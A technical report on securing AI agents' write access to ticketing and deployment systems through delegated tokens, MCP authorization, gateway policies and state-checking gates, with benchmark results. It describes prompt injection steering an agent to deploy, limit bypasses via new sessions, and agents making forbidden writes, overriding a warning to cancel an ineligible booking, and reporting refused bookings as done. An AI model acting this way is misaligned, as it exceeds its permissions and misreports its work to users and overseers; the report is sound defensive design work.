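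The engineer's identity comes from the company's ordinary sign-in system, and the agent never receives the password. According to NIST, people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. Every log then records the agent's actions as the person's, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent approved a deployment.

Delegation connects the two identities by giving the agent part of the engineer's authority for a task. The agent's permissions should be the overlap between what the engineer may do and what the company allows this agent to do, so an engineer with no deployment rights cannot deploy through the agent. If the engineer may deploy the checkout service and the customer database, and the agent may deploy the checkout and search services, the agent may deploy only the checkout service on this engineer's behalf.

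The last step turns the delegation into something that the gateway can verify. OAuth, the common web standard for giving one program limited access to another, includes an operation called token exchange. The agent's software presents proof of the engineer's sign-in and proof of the agent's identity to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a new token for one purpose. Decoded, it might contain this:

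```json
{"sub":   "engineer-17",
 "act":   {"sub": "ops-agent-3"},
 "aud":   "https://gateway.shop.example",
 "scope": "checkout:deploy",
 "exp":   1796463900}
```

The `sub` field (subject) names the engineer, and `act` (actor) names the agent acting for them. The `aud` field (audience) restricts the token to the gateway, `scope` lists what it permits, and `exp` sets when it expires. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the agent can't change a field without invalidating the token. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also calls for tokens that preserve both identities.

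A scope like `checkout:deploy` is still coarse because it doesn't specify a version or environment. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request something more specific, such as permission to release one version to production. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the delegation through a chain of agents and services so that permissions narrow at each handover.

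The gateway's request to the deployment system is a weak point in this chain. If the gateway signs in with a single API key, the deployment system applies that key's permissions without receiving engineer 17's identity. AWS lists this among its anti-patterns because systems further along can't apply a user's limits without knowing who the user is. Several outbound methods that AWS's gateway supports, such as API keys, identify the gateway and not the user. With those methods, only the gateway's rules can enforce each user's limits. AWS gives the example of a rule that lets a clinician reschedule appointments only for patients on the clinician's own list.

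Delegated identity does little against prompt injection. If a customer's comment on the incident report leads the agent to request a deployment, the token still names engineer 17 and the operations agent, both of whom are entitled to deploy. The token records whom the agent is working for, but not whose text prompted the call. Jin's definition of a confused deputy includes this case, since it covers an unintended purpose as well as an unintended person. Matching identities can detect the wrong person, but no field in the token records the purpose of a request.

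### What the MCP rules require

The current authorization rules for MCP date from 28 July 2026 and build on OAuth. The client obtains a token from the authorization server and presents it to the MCP server, which validates it and applies its own policy. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, stresses that an MCP server does not issue tokens itself and that the authorization server may belong to someone else.

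Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how a client gets and uses an access token. A client that calls a protected server without a token gets an error that gives the location of the authorization server and, ideally, the scopes the client needs. The client sends the user to the authorization server to approve the request, and names the MCP server the token is for. It then attaches the token to every HTTP request. The MCP server must verify that the token was meant for it, and it "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens".

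The ban on forwarding tokens matters for a gateway because any token the gateway could forward to the ticketing API would have to be valid there. The agent could then present the same token directly and bypass the gateway. The gateway therefore needs a separate credential for its outgoing requests, as in the custody arrangement. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges, however, that binding a token to one server works only when the authorization server supports it.

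A proxy can still become a confused deputy at the moment of consent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the risk for proxies that use one fixed client identity at a third-party API, which therefore can't distinguish the programs behind the proxy. If the user has approved the proxy once and the browser remembers it, a malicious program that registers with the proxy may gain access using the old approval. The natural remedy is for the proxy to ask the user to approve each program separately. The July revision deprecated the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but proxies that keep it for older clients still need this protection.

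Another rule works against least privilege. When a token's scopes don't cover an operation, the server returns the scopes required, and the client can ask the user for more. Under the specification, the client should request the new scopes together with all those it asked for earlier, so that it keeps permissions it needs for other operations. The token's scopes can therefore only grow during a session. An agent that has deployed once, with approval, may keep `checkout:deploy` while it goes on to read customers' comments. The government agencies recommend revoking elevated rights as soon as the subtask is finished. A company can follow both the rule and this recommendation by sending deployments through a separate client whose tokens expire within minutes.

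These authorization rules are optional, so an MCP implementation can conform to the protocol with no authorization. Local tool servers that communicate through pipes should not follow the OAuth rules, and instead take their credentials from their environment (the settings of the machine or process they run in). An agent with a command line on the same machine may be able to read those settings, so a local server is a poor place for a write credential unless the server runs under a separate account.

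The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May before the revision, reports that many implementations omit authentication. Those that include it often don't distinguish between creating, reading, updating and deleting. In the agency's example, users grant GitHub's MCP server blanket access, so the tools could read from private repositories and write to public ones without the user's awareness. The new revision gives developers a better way to request narrow scopes, but it can't make a provider offer them.

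### How far government guidance has got

In their May guidance, the six agencies say agents should get credentials that expire when the job is done, with a new credential for each high-impact action. A central service should decide whether to allow each request while the agent runs. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker compromises one component of a support agent, and the agent then uses cached permissions to call account functions that needed a new check each time. The agencies also say agents should be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs of their actions.

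The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Filing a ticket fits that description, but deploying to production hardly does. A company that lets its agents deploy to production has therefore gone beyond the advice, however well it manages their credentials.

Detailed instructions are further off. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents, with automated deployment pipelines as one possible case. Much of the paper is a list of questions, including how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would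 address the gap that prompt injection exploits. The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of those comments and still invites more. The project's documents do not yet include the planned practice guide, which is meant to contain worked examples from NIST's laboratories.

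## How can a wrapper control what is written and where it goes?

Once the mediation layer holds the only write credential, its rules determine which writes reach the ticketing and deployment systems. Many useful rules need only the call and the caller's verified identity. They can limit the operation, the fields it sets, the values in those fields, the destination, the number of writes and the text. Rules that depend on the record's current contents need more information.

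### Operations and fields

The simplest rule is a list of allowed operations. The online shop's operations agent needs to create tickets, comment on them and request releases. It never needs to delete a project, so the wrapper shouldn't offer that operation.

The AWS gateway that keeps credentials away from agents is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's platform for running them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers can attach a policy engine to the gateway to evaluate each tool call before it is forwarded. The gateway also removes a tool from the agent's list if the policy would always refuse it, but keeps any tool the policy would allow in at least some circumstances, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. An agent may therefore find `create_ticket` on its list and still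 be refused for a particular queue. Hiding tools mainly avoids wasted calls. The gateway still has to check every call, because an agent can pick up a tool's name from a document it reads.

Filtering operations by name works only if each name stands for one operation. Atlassian, which makes the ticketing system Jira and the code host Bitbucket, shows agents a short list of main tools and lets them search for the rest. According to Atlassian's *Supported tools*, agents run the tools they find this way through `executeRead`, `executeWrite` or `executeDestructive`. A gateway that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish one `executeWrite` operation from another. Atlassian publishes a flat list of all its tools for gateways that need one. A company that filters by name should use that list and block the three general tools.

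A permitted operation may still accept too many fields. Jira's `editJiraIssue` can change any editable field of a ticket, and some changes have effects outside the ticket. For example, raising the priority might wake an engineer at night. The layer should list the fields the agent may set and reject any call that contains others. Silently dropping the extra fields would be worse, because the agent could then report a change that never happened.

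A wrapper should fill in some fields itself rather than leave them to the agent. Redpanda, a data-streaming company, offers an MCP server for ServiceNow, a ticketing system. The server signs in with a single account. When it creates an incident, the agent supplies the requesting user's identifier in a field called `caller_id`, so a confused or manipulated agent could file the incident in somebody else's name. A wrapper can prevent this by copying the identifier from the user's signed token.

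### Types and ranges

A tool's schema gives the type of each argument, such as text or a whole number, but checking the type isn't enough for amounts. AWS's *QuickStart* sets up a refund tool that accepts any whole number and a rule that permits the refund if `amount < 1000`. A refund of minus $5,000 satisfies that rule and could charge the customer, depending on the refund system. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a smaller error. It states a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Tests at the edges of the range, including zero and negative numbers, would find both errors.

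For the shop's tickets, the priority should come from a fixed list and the title should have a maximum length. A release needs an exact version number. If the layer accepts `latest`, customers may get a newer version than anyone intended when the agent made the request.

### Where the write goes

For its routing checks, the shop might keep a list of permitted destinations for each agent:

```yaml
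ops-agent:
  ticket_projects: [PAYMENTS]
  repositories:    [shop/checkout]
  cloud_accounts:  [shop-staging]
  releases:        [checkout/staging]
```

An allow-list names what the agent may reach and refuses everything else. This also makes spelling differences less risky. If the ticketing system treats `search` and `SEARCH` as the same queue, a block-list that contains only one of them can be bypassed with the other. An allow-list refuses any unexpected spelling, which is annoying but safe.

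The last line of the list pairs each service with an environment because separate lists could permit the wrong combinations. Suppose the agent may release the checkout service to production but the search service only to staging. Separate lists would have to include both services and both environments, so they would also permit releasing search to production.

Every operation that can change a destination needs the routing check. An agent that may create tickets only in `PAYMENTS` can still put one in another queue if it has an unchecked operation for moving tickets. Some writes also have a second destination that doesn't appear in the call. At Cloudflare, a network and security company, merging code usually triggers a deployment. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) describes the company's control layer for agents' writes, which blocks the merge tool for this reason and leaves merging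 to people. If the shop limits its release tool to staging but lets the agent merge into a branch that deploys automatically to production, the agent can still deploy to production because the routing check doesn't cover merges.

#### Looking up an opaque identifier

Ticketing systems can also use opaque identifiers, like the volume ID in the PocketOS deletion. Sim's *Create, read, update, and delete ServiceNow records* documents a connector that takes an internal identifier, called a `sys_id`, for the assignment group (the team that will receive an incident) unless the customer turns on readable names.

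If the permitted queues are few and stable, the layer can simply list their identifiers. Storage volumes come and go, so for those it has to find out what an identifier refers to:

1. The layer takes the volume's identifier from the call.
2. It asks the hosting provider, with its own read-only credential, which project and environments use that volume.
3. It compares all of those environments with the agent's list and refuses the call if any is missing from it.
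4. It also refuses if the provider doesn't answer or doesn't recognise the identifier.
5. Otherwise it forwards the call with the same identifier.

The wrapper must not rely on the agent to identify which environment a write will affect. The PocketOS agent could easily have passed its wrong guess about staging as an `environment` argument.

AgentCore's policy rules can't fetch outside data, so a second component has to supply it. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, custom functions that the gateway runs before it evaluates the policy. In the example, an interceptor looks up a user's region and adds it to the call's arguments, where a policy rule can read it. An interceptor could similarly add the volume's real environment to a deletion call.

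AWS's sample code overwrites any region already in the arguments, which is right because the agent could have supplied a false one. It also labels a user with no recorded region `UNKNOWN`. The example is meant to keep users in the EU from accessing individual insurance claims, but a rule that forbids only `EU` would let an `UNKNOWN` user through. For the same reason, a rule for volumes should permit `staging` rather than just forbid `production`, so that the gateway refuses any volume it can't identify.

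#### Taking the choice away from the agent

A wrapper can also set the destination itself, as `file_payments_incident` does. To serve several teams with one operation, it can derive the queue from the caller's identity:

```python
QUEUES = {"payments": "PAYMENTS", "search": "SEARCH"}

def file_team_incident(caller, title, priority):
    queue = QUEUES[caller.team]    # team comes from the signed token
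    return tickets.create(project=queue, type="Incident",
                          title=title, priority=priority)
```

If the token's team isn't in the table, the function stops with an error before it writes anything. The table still has to be correct, because a wrong entry would send all of a team's tickets to the wrong place.

### Two requests and one policy

Suppose the incident report mentions that search is slow as well. The operations agent, working for an engineer on the payments team, decides to file a ticket with the search team and to release a fix to production. It sends two calls:

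```json
{"name": "Tickets___create_ticket",
 "arguments": {"project": "SEARCH",
               "title": "Slow results since 09:40",
               "priority": "high"}}

{"name": "Deploy___release",
 "arguments": {"service": "checkout",
               "version": "4.18.2",
               "environment": "production"}}
```

The gateway has one rule, written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed:

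```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Tickets___create_ticket",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/ops"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "payments" &&
  context.input.project == "PAYMENTS"
};
```

Line by line, it works like this:

- `permit` means that a matching call may go ahead. Cedar's other kind of rule is `forbid`.
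- The `principal` line requires a caller who signed in through OAuth.
- The `action` line names one tool, `create_ticket`, on a connected system that the shop has called `Tickets`.
- The `resource` line names the gateway where the rule applies, with its address shortened here.
- `when` introduces conditions that must all be true.
- The two `Tag` lines check that the caller's token contains a team and that the team is payments.
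- The `context.input` line checks the queue that the agent put in its call.

In the last two conditions, the team comes from the signed token, but the model supplies the queue and could give any value. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out the same difference in a similar rule.

Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so a policy doesn't need an explicit default-deny rule. A matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, regardless of their order. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this for an emergency stop, a single `forbid` that covers every caller and every tool.

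The gateway refuses both calls. The ticket fails the final condition, since `SEARCH` is not `PAYMENTS`, and no rule mentions releases at all. For each call, the agent gets an error like this one, shortened slightly:

```json
{"result": {"isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "Tool Execution Denied: ... [No policy applies to the request (denied by default).]"}]}}
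```

The message is accurate but not much help, because the agent can't tell from it whether the queue, the team or the tool was the problem. A wrapper can return something more useful:

```text
Refused: this agent files tickets only in PAYMENTS, not SEARCH.
Refused: this agent cannot release to production. Ask the on-call engineer.
```

A clear message gives the agent a legitimate next step, which may make it less likely to look for a way around the rule. It can also lead the agent to file the search problem in `PAYMENTS`, where the rule allows it but nobody on the search team will read it.

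### A narrow operation or a filtered one

The `file_team_incident` wrapper and a proxy that filters Jira's general operation for creating issues could give the shop's ticket queues the same protection, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

| | Wrapper: `file_team_incident` | Proxy: filtered `createJiraIssue` |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplies | A title and a priority | Any field the operation accepts |
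| Another team's queue | The agent has no argument for it | The proxy compares the queue and refuses |
| The vendor adds a field | The agent can't use it until a developer adds it | The agent can use it unless the rules reject unlisted fields |
| The agent needs a new kind of ticket | A developer writes and tests another operation | An administrator changes a rule |

The wrapper is safer for the few writes that an agent makes every day, since there is less to check and less for the model to get wrong. A proxy suits an agent that uses many different operations, because writing a wrapper for each would be tedious. Wrappers also tend to grow, and a developer tired of requests for new fields may add an `extra_fields` argument that goes straight to the API. The wrapper can then do everything the general operation can, without the proxy's checks.

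### How many writes, and how fast

Roe-Meschke and Johnson begin with an imaginary engineer, Joe, who has several agents running in three sessions. One agent, given too broad a prompt for a cleanup task, closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Each closure could pass every check described so far, because Joe is allowed to close those tickets and nothing is wrong with any single call. WriteGuard's controls include a risk level and an on/off switch for each tool, and labels and logs that identify the agent's session. These would help Joe's colleagues find the faulty agent much sooner, but if agents are allowed to close tickets at all, only a limit on how many they can close would prevent the mass closure.

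Plain Cedar can't count requests because it evaluates each one separately. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that refuses a fourth money transfer within five minutes and another that refuses a transfer once the running total reaches 3,000. The shop could write a similar rule for closing tickets.

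The wording of such a rule matters when an agent sends several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an AWS example with a $5,000 cap and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000:

| Transfer | Total if the rule counts completed transfers | Total if the rule counts requests |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
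| Second | $0, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| Third | $0, allowed | $6,000, refused |

None of the transfers has finished when the checks run, so a rule that counts only completed transfers allows all $6,000. Counting requests instead prevents this, but a transfer that later fails still uses up part of the allowance.

These limits also apply only within one session, and the caller chooses the session ID. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the limit restrains only agents that cooperate. With three sessions, Joe's agents would get three allowances. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, changing a temporal rule also ends the active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. A firm limit has to count by something the agent can't change, such as the identity in its token. AWS recommends rate limits for each agent at both the gateway and the tool's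 own API. The shop might add a daily total for each engineer, covering all of their agents.

### Filtering the text

A ticket in the right queue can still contain text that should never be there. Some of this text is easy to describe, and ServiceNow offers a gateway that blocks tool calls containing regulated data such as social security and credit card numbers. A pattern for card numbers gives the same result every time and is simple to test, but it may miss digits that an agent writes out as words.

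Other filters rely on a model. AgentCore rules can use a score from a separate service that looks for sensitive information or signs of a prompt attack. Microsoft says its toolkit for controlling agents includes a classifier that tries to detect dangerous aims however the agent words them. The rule that acts on a score can be strict, but the score may be wrong. These filters are a useful addition to the limits on operations and destinations when text is hard to describe with a pattern.

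No filter of this kind would have helped the Philadelphia police. The false tip was plausible and contained no card number, threat or injected instruction. The witness didn't exist, but a filter couldn't have detected that from the text alone.

### Checking the rules themselves

Keeping rules in a policy language, apart from the agent's code, lets a security team review and change them without touching the agent. Cedar, one such language, leaves out loops and anything that depends on earlier requests, so software can translate the rules into logical formulas and check them for mistakes. AWS gives the example of a rule that could never permit anything because it required a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. In another example, the analysis shows that a condition an administrator added to an exception makes the policy permit more, although the change looks like a restriction.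 The new version would allow an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product that the old one would have blocked.

The analysis compares rules only with each other and with the tools' schemas, not with what the company intended, so it wouldn't flag a refund limit that permits negative amounts. InfoQ reports that rules using Dogwood's conditions on past actions can't be analyzed this way, and AWS gives that as its reason for creating a separate language. A company can keep its routing rules in plain Cedar and use Dogwood only for rules that need to count past actions.

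Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source alternative that Microsoft introduced as a public preview in April 2026. It also checks each call before it runs, and accepts rules in Cedar, in Rego or in YAML, a plain format for settings. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that many companies already use for their cloud systems. The shop's ticket rule might look like this in Rego:

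```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "create_ticket"
  input.caller.team == "payments"
  input.arguments.project == "PAYMENTS"
}
```

The first line makes denial the default, which is built into Cedar. Without it, a call that matches no rule gets no answer, and the outcome depends on how the surrounding software handles a missing answer. Rego also doesn't define what `input` contains, which depends on the same software, so Microsoft has added a specification to the toolkit that standardises the inputs and the points at which checks run.

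A policy's default action can matter more than the language the policy is written in. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* reproduces a sample YAML policy whose default action is `allow`, with a rule that denies actions of the types `drop`, `delete` and `truncate`. That policy would allow both the ticket for the search team and the production release, because neither is a deletion. Microsoft tells customers to review and adapt its sample rules before using them in production. In April the toolkit evaluated each call separately, so it couldn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

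Under default denial, a forgotten permission stops legitimate work. AWS suggests starting in a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it, then switching to enforcement once the logged decisions look right. The rules block nothing during that trial, so the agent should not yet have access to anything the shop can't risk losing.

### What the ticketing vendors offer

Ticketing systems offer some of these controls themselves. Atlassian says its MCP server handles more than five million tool calls a day, nearly a third of them writes. Administrators can allow or block reading, writing and searching in each Atlassian app, such as Jira. The tools that delete tickets or manage projects are off by default. When an administrator has blocked writing, the agent gets an error saying that the organisation's admin "has not authorized the write permission".

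However, the switches are coarse. In a feature request on Atlassian's *Rovo Admin* page, customers who track working hours with an add-on want to stop agents from editing Jira's time records, but their only switch would also stop agents from creating tickets and adding comments. Bitbucket's write group also covers several actions: opening a pull request (a proposed code change), merging it and running a pipeline. A company that wants agents to propose changes but not merge them needs another control, such as a gateway or the repository's own rules.

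The write switches also don't distinguish between Jira projects. The engineer's own permissions determine where an agent can write, so an agent working for someone who can file tickets in every queue can do so too. Atlassian's control for specific sites and items of content covers only reading, and Atlassian doesn't enforce it for agents that sign in with an API token. Administrators should check the setting for future additions, because it can extend an existing approval to new permissions without a review.

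ServiceNow's controls are closer to a wrapper. An administrator chooses the tools on each MCP server, and the company recommends a separate server for each use case. Agents can't run ServiceNow's automated workflows until an administrator creates a specific permission for each one. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* also describes how to keep an agent from inheriting all the roles of the user who started it. The shop could build a small ServiceNow operation that files an incident for the caller's team and make it the only write tool on the operations agent's server.

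## How can a wrapper tell whether a write fits the current state?

The operations agent's release request can name a permitted service, a permitted environment and an exact version, and still be a mistake because that version failed its tests. The request doesn't include the test results, so state validation needs read access to the systems that hold such facts.

Many rules can't be checked from a call's arguments alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examines the written policy for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Yu and colleagues used. A check could decide 14 of the policy's 43 requirements from the arguments. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on something the agent must first look up.

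### A gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three inputs:

```text
g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}
```

The first two inputs come from the agent's call. The third, `db_state`, is the current contents of the database, which the gate reads directly. The gate calls no model and writes nothing, so the same call and the same state always produce the same decision. If the gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. Several gates can run in sequence, and the first rejection blocks the call.

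Suppose the online shop tracks each planned change in a ticket with four possible statuses. The gate needs a list of the permitted moves between them:

```python
NEXT = {"open":      {"in_review"},
        "in_review": {"open", "approved"},
        "approved":  {"closed"},
        "closed":    set()}

def status_gate(tool_name, args, db_state):
    if tool_name != "set_status":
        return "allow"             # other gates cover other tools
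    current = db_state.tickets[args["ticket"]].status
    if args["status"] in NEXT[current]:
        return "allow"
    return f"reject: ticket is {current}"
```

A call that sets ticket 4821 to `approved` succeeds because the ticket is in review. The same call for ticket 4822 fails because that ticket is still open and nobody has reviewed the change. The calls differ only in the ticket number, so the wrapper can't tell from the arguments alone which one to allow. It has to check each ticket's current status. As with routing checks, this check has to cover every operation that can make the change, including a general edit tool that accepts a status field.

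A release depends on more facts. Here the agent asks to release two versions of the checkout service on the same afternoon:

| Condition | Version 4.18.2 | Version 4.18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| This version passed its tests | Yes | Yes |
| This version has a current approval | Yes, until 18:00 | No, the approval covers 4.18.2 |
| No release freeze is in force | Correct | Correct |
| Gate's answer | Allow | Reject |

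The gate rejects version 4.18.3 even if its only change is a one-line correction added after the approval, since the approver never saw that line. If the gate checked only that the ticket was approved, it would let the new version through. The gate must also get its facts from the build system, the ticket and the release calendar, not from an argument the agent passes, such as `tests_passed: true`.

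### Wrong states without an error

Some external systems perform these checks themselves, but the airline tools in τ²-bench mostly don't. The policy allows cancellation only in certain cases, such as within 24 hours of booking or if the customer has insurance. But `cancel_reservation` cancels any reservation that exists, and the policy document warns that "the API does not check", as *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out. An agent that cancels an ineligible booking receives an ordinary success message.

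Reddy and colleagues call the result a silent wrong state, meaning that the final database is wrong but no tool has returned an error. When they ran gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks without gates, 78% of the failures they observed were of this kind. Retrying doesn't help in these cases because the operator has no sign that anything failed.

Reading the transcript afterwards is a poor substitute for a gate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service conversations from the same benchmark and had a language model judge each one. Two people separately labelled 120 of them and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden write. The model judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

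Im's simplest check caught all 11 without using a model. It compared whether a write had occurred with whether the task called for one. However, it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a write, and no company has such a key for its real customers.

### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline:

- The cancellation gate rejects a cancellation unless the reservation qualifies under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown.
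- The baggage gate rejects updates that charge wrongly for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-before-write gate rejects a write to a record that the agent has not read in that session.

The first experiment ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 played the customer. The benchmark scored each run on its outcome, including the final database. A second experiment repeated the first with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, and another tested the same gates on a stronger model, gpt-5.2.

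| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini is solid for these tasks, since two measurements of it nearly matched. The gpt-5.2 result has not been replicated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, a gate fired in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 runs, so even a much better model attempted forbidden writes. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

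Consistency improved more than the average did. Gpt-4o-mini succeeded on all five attempts at 4 of the 50 tasks (8%) without gates and 13 (26%) with them.

A gate that can only block writes still makes an agent more successful on these tasks, because a forbidden write leaves the final database in the wrong state and the run fails whatever the agent does next. If the gate blocks the write, the agent can still explain the refusal to the customer, which is often the correct outcome. In one task the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, but the gate checks the booking instead of relying on what the customer says. Across several model settings, agents with gates solved this task 16 times out of 16, and those without gates at most once in 16.

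#### Where the gain comes from

Gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks. On those, gpt-4o-mini's success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks recovers the overall gain:

```text
26/50 × 19.2  +  24/50 × 5.0  =  10.0 + 2.4  ≈  12.4 points
```

The 2.4 points are probably due to chance, because a gate that never fires can't change a run and the confidence interval for those 24 tasks includes zero. That leaves about 10 points that could plausibly be due to the gates. The same calculation for gpt-5.2 gives 18/50 × 33.3 − 32/50 × 2.5, or about 10.4 points, with the tasks where no gate fired lowering the total slightly.

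The formula also shows why a reported gain doesn't transfer from one company to another. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because agents often broke the policy on them. If a company's agents seldom attempt a forbidden write, the first term is small, however good the company's gates are.

### A gate can be wrong every time

A deterministic gate gives the same result for the same input, even if its rule is wrong. To measure each gate's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, Reddy and colleagues checked the rejected calls against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided that write. They included a fifth gate, for basic-economy fares, that they had left out of the main experiment.

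| Gate | Rejected calls | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was part of the set that produced the 12.4-point gain, but it blocked legitimate work 40 times out of 42. At a real airline, it would have wrongly turned away dozens of customers.

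Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by 2 points. Removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6 points, even the passenger gate, which had never made a wrong rejection. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. All 161 of its rejections were correct, which supports their conclusion, but a 2-point loss is small compared with the 12-point gain, and differences of that size could easily be noise. The audit is better evidence of which gates reject correctly than of how much each one adds to success.

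Measured precision also depends on the reference rules used to check the refusals. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with a second set that they had written by hand. The handwritten rules agreed with all 228 refusals, but some of those refusals were wrong. The policy allows customers to upgrade the cabin on a basic-economy ticket, but both sets of rules blocked this because of the same misreading, so comparing them could not expose the error. A separate model found it by reviewing the refusals against the full policy.

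#### Bad inputs to a good rule

A correct rule fails if the gate receives the wrong state. Im also tested safeguards that examined the evidence before a write, asked the agent to correct rejected writes, or stopped the conversation. Without them, 11.1% of conversations contained a forbidden write, and adding them did not significantly reduce that share. The safeguards used a digest of the evidence. In the cases Im traced, the digest had dropped facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the safeguards rejected valid requests.

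In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested an agent on projects whose steps had to happen in order. A gate tracked which steps were done, and the researchers deliberately corrupted its records. With accurate records, the agent completed 98% of the projects without an error. That fell to 72% with just under one false entry per project, and to 6% with six or seven. A gate on a ticketing system should therefore read the ticket itself rather than a summary or cached copy.

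#### After the rejection

On one airline task, gpt-4o-mini failed all five attempts because it kept making calls that the gates rejected instead of finding a permitted plan. The gates prevented the forbidden write, but the customer got no useful answer. In production, such a loop would need a limit on retries and a person to take over.

The opposite problem is an agent that doesn't notice the rejection. In one of Zhang and colleagues' set-ups, the agent learned that a booking had been refused only on its next turn. In 70 of 86 such cases, its reply to the user read as though the booking had been made. When the refusal arrived in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

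### Where a gate adds little

Reddy and colleagues used the benchmark's shop tasks as a control. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, the shop's tools contain 32 built-in checks, so trying to cancel an order that has already shipped returns an error and changes nothing. With gates added, successes on eight shop tasks fell from 40 in 64 runs to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in a gate that rejected corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, where bad calls mostly return errors, a gate never fired in 200 tasks.

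If the ticketing system already refuses to close an unapproved ticket, a gate with the same rule adds a second place for bugs. But a system may enforce only some of its rules. In the same shop tasks, the tools check an order's status but not whether the customer agreed to the change, and all the violations that Yu and colleagues counted got past them. Missing confirmations accounted for 84% of the refusals by Yu and colleagues' gate. Task success hardly changed with the gate, going from 52.4% to 50.2%, partly because the benchmark gives credit for a correct final state even when nobody asked the customer. On a strict reading of the confirmation rule, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate contained a violation.

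Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on the airline tasks too. They also tried two weaker ways of giving the agent the same information, with an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, as the agent:

| What the agent got | Success | Forbidden writes carried out in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy only | 39% | 26 |
| Also the relevant state and rules after each lookup | 52% | 4 |
| Also a warning that a repeated call overrides | 49% | 8 |
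| Also a gate | 54% | 0 |

The three additions had success rates too close to rank, but they differed in how many invalid writes they let through. Under pressure from a customer, one agent overrode the warning and cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture". Only the gate let no invalid writes through, which matters when a write must never happen. If a company mostly wants its agent to finish more tasks, showing it the current state may be nearly enough.

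The gate made no clear difference with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Only 7 of its 200 runs without the gate contained a violation the gate could have caught. Its mistakes were mostly choosing the wrong flight or payment method in a change that the policy allowed. A state check can establish that a customer may change flights, but not which flight the customer wanted.

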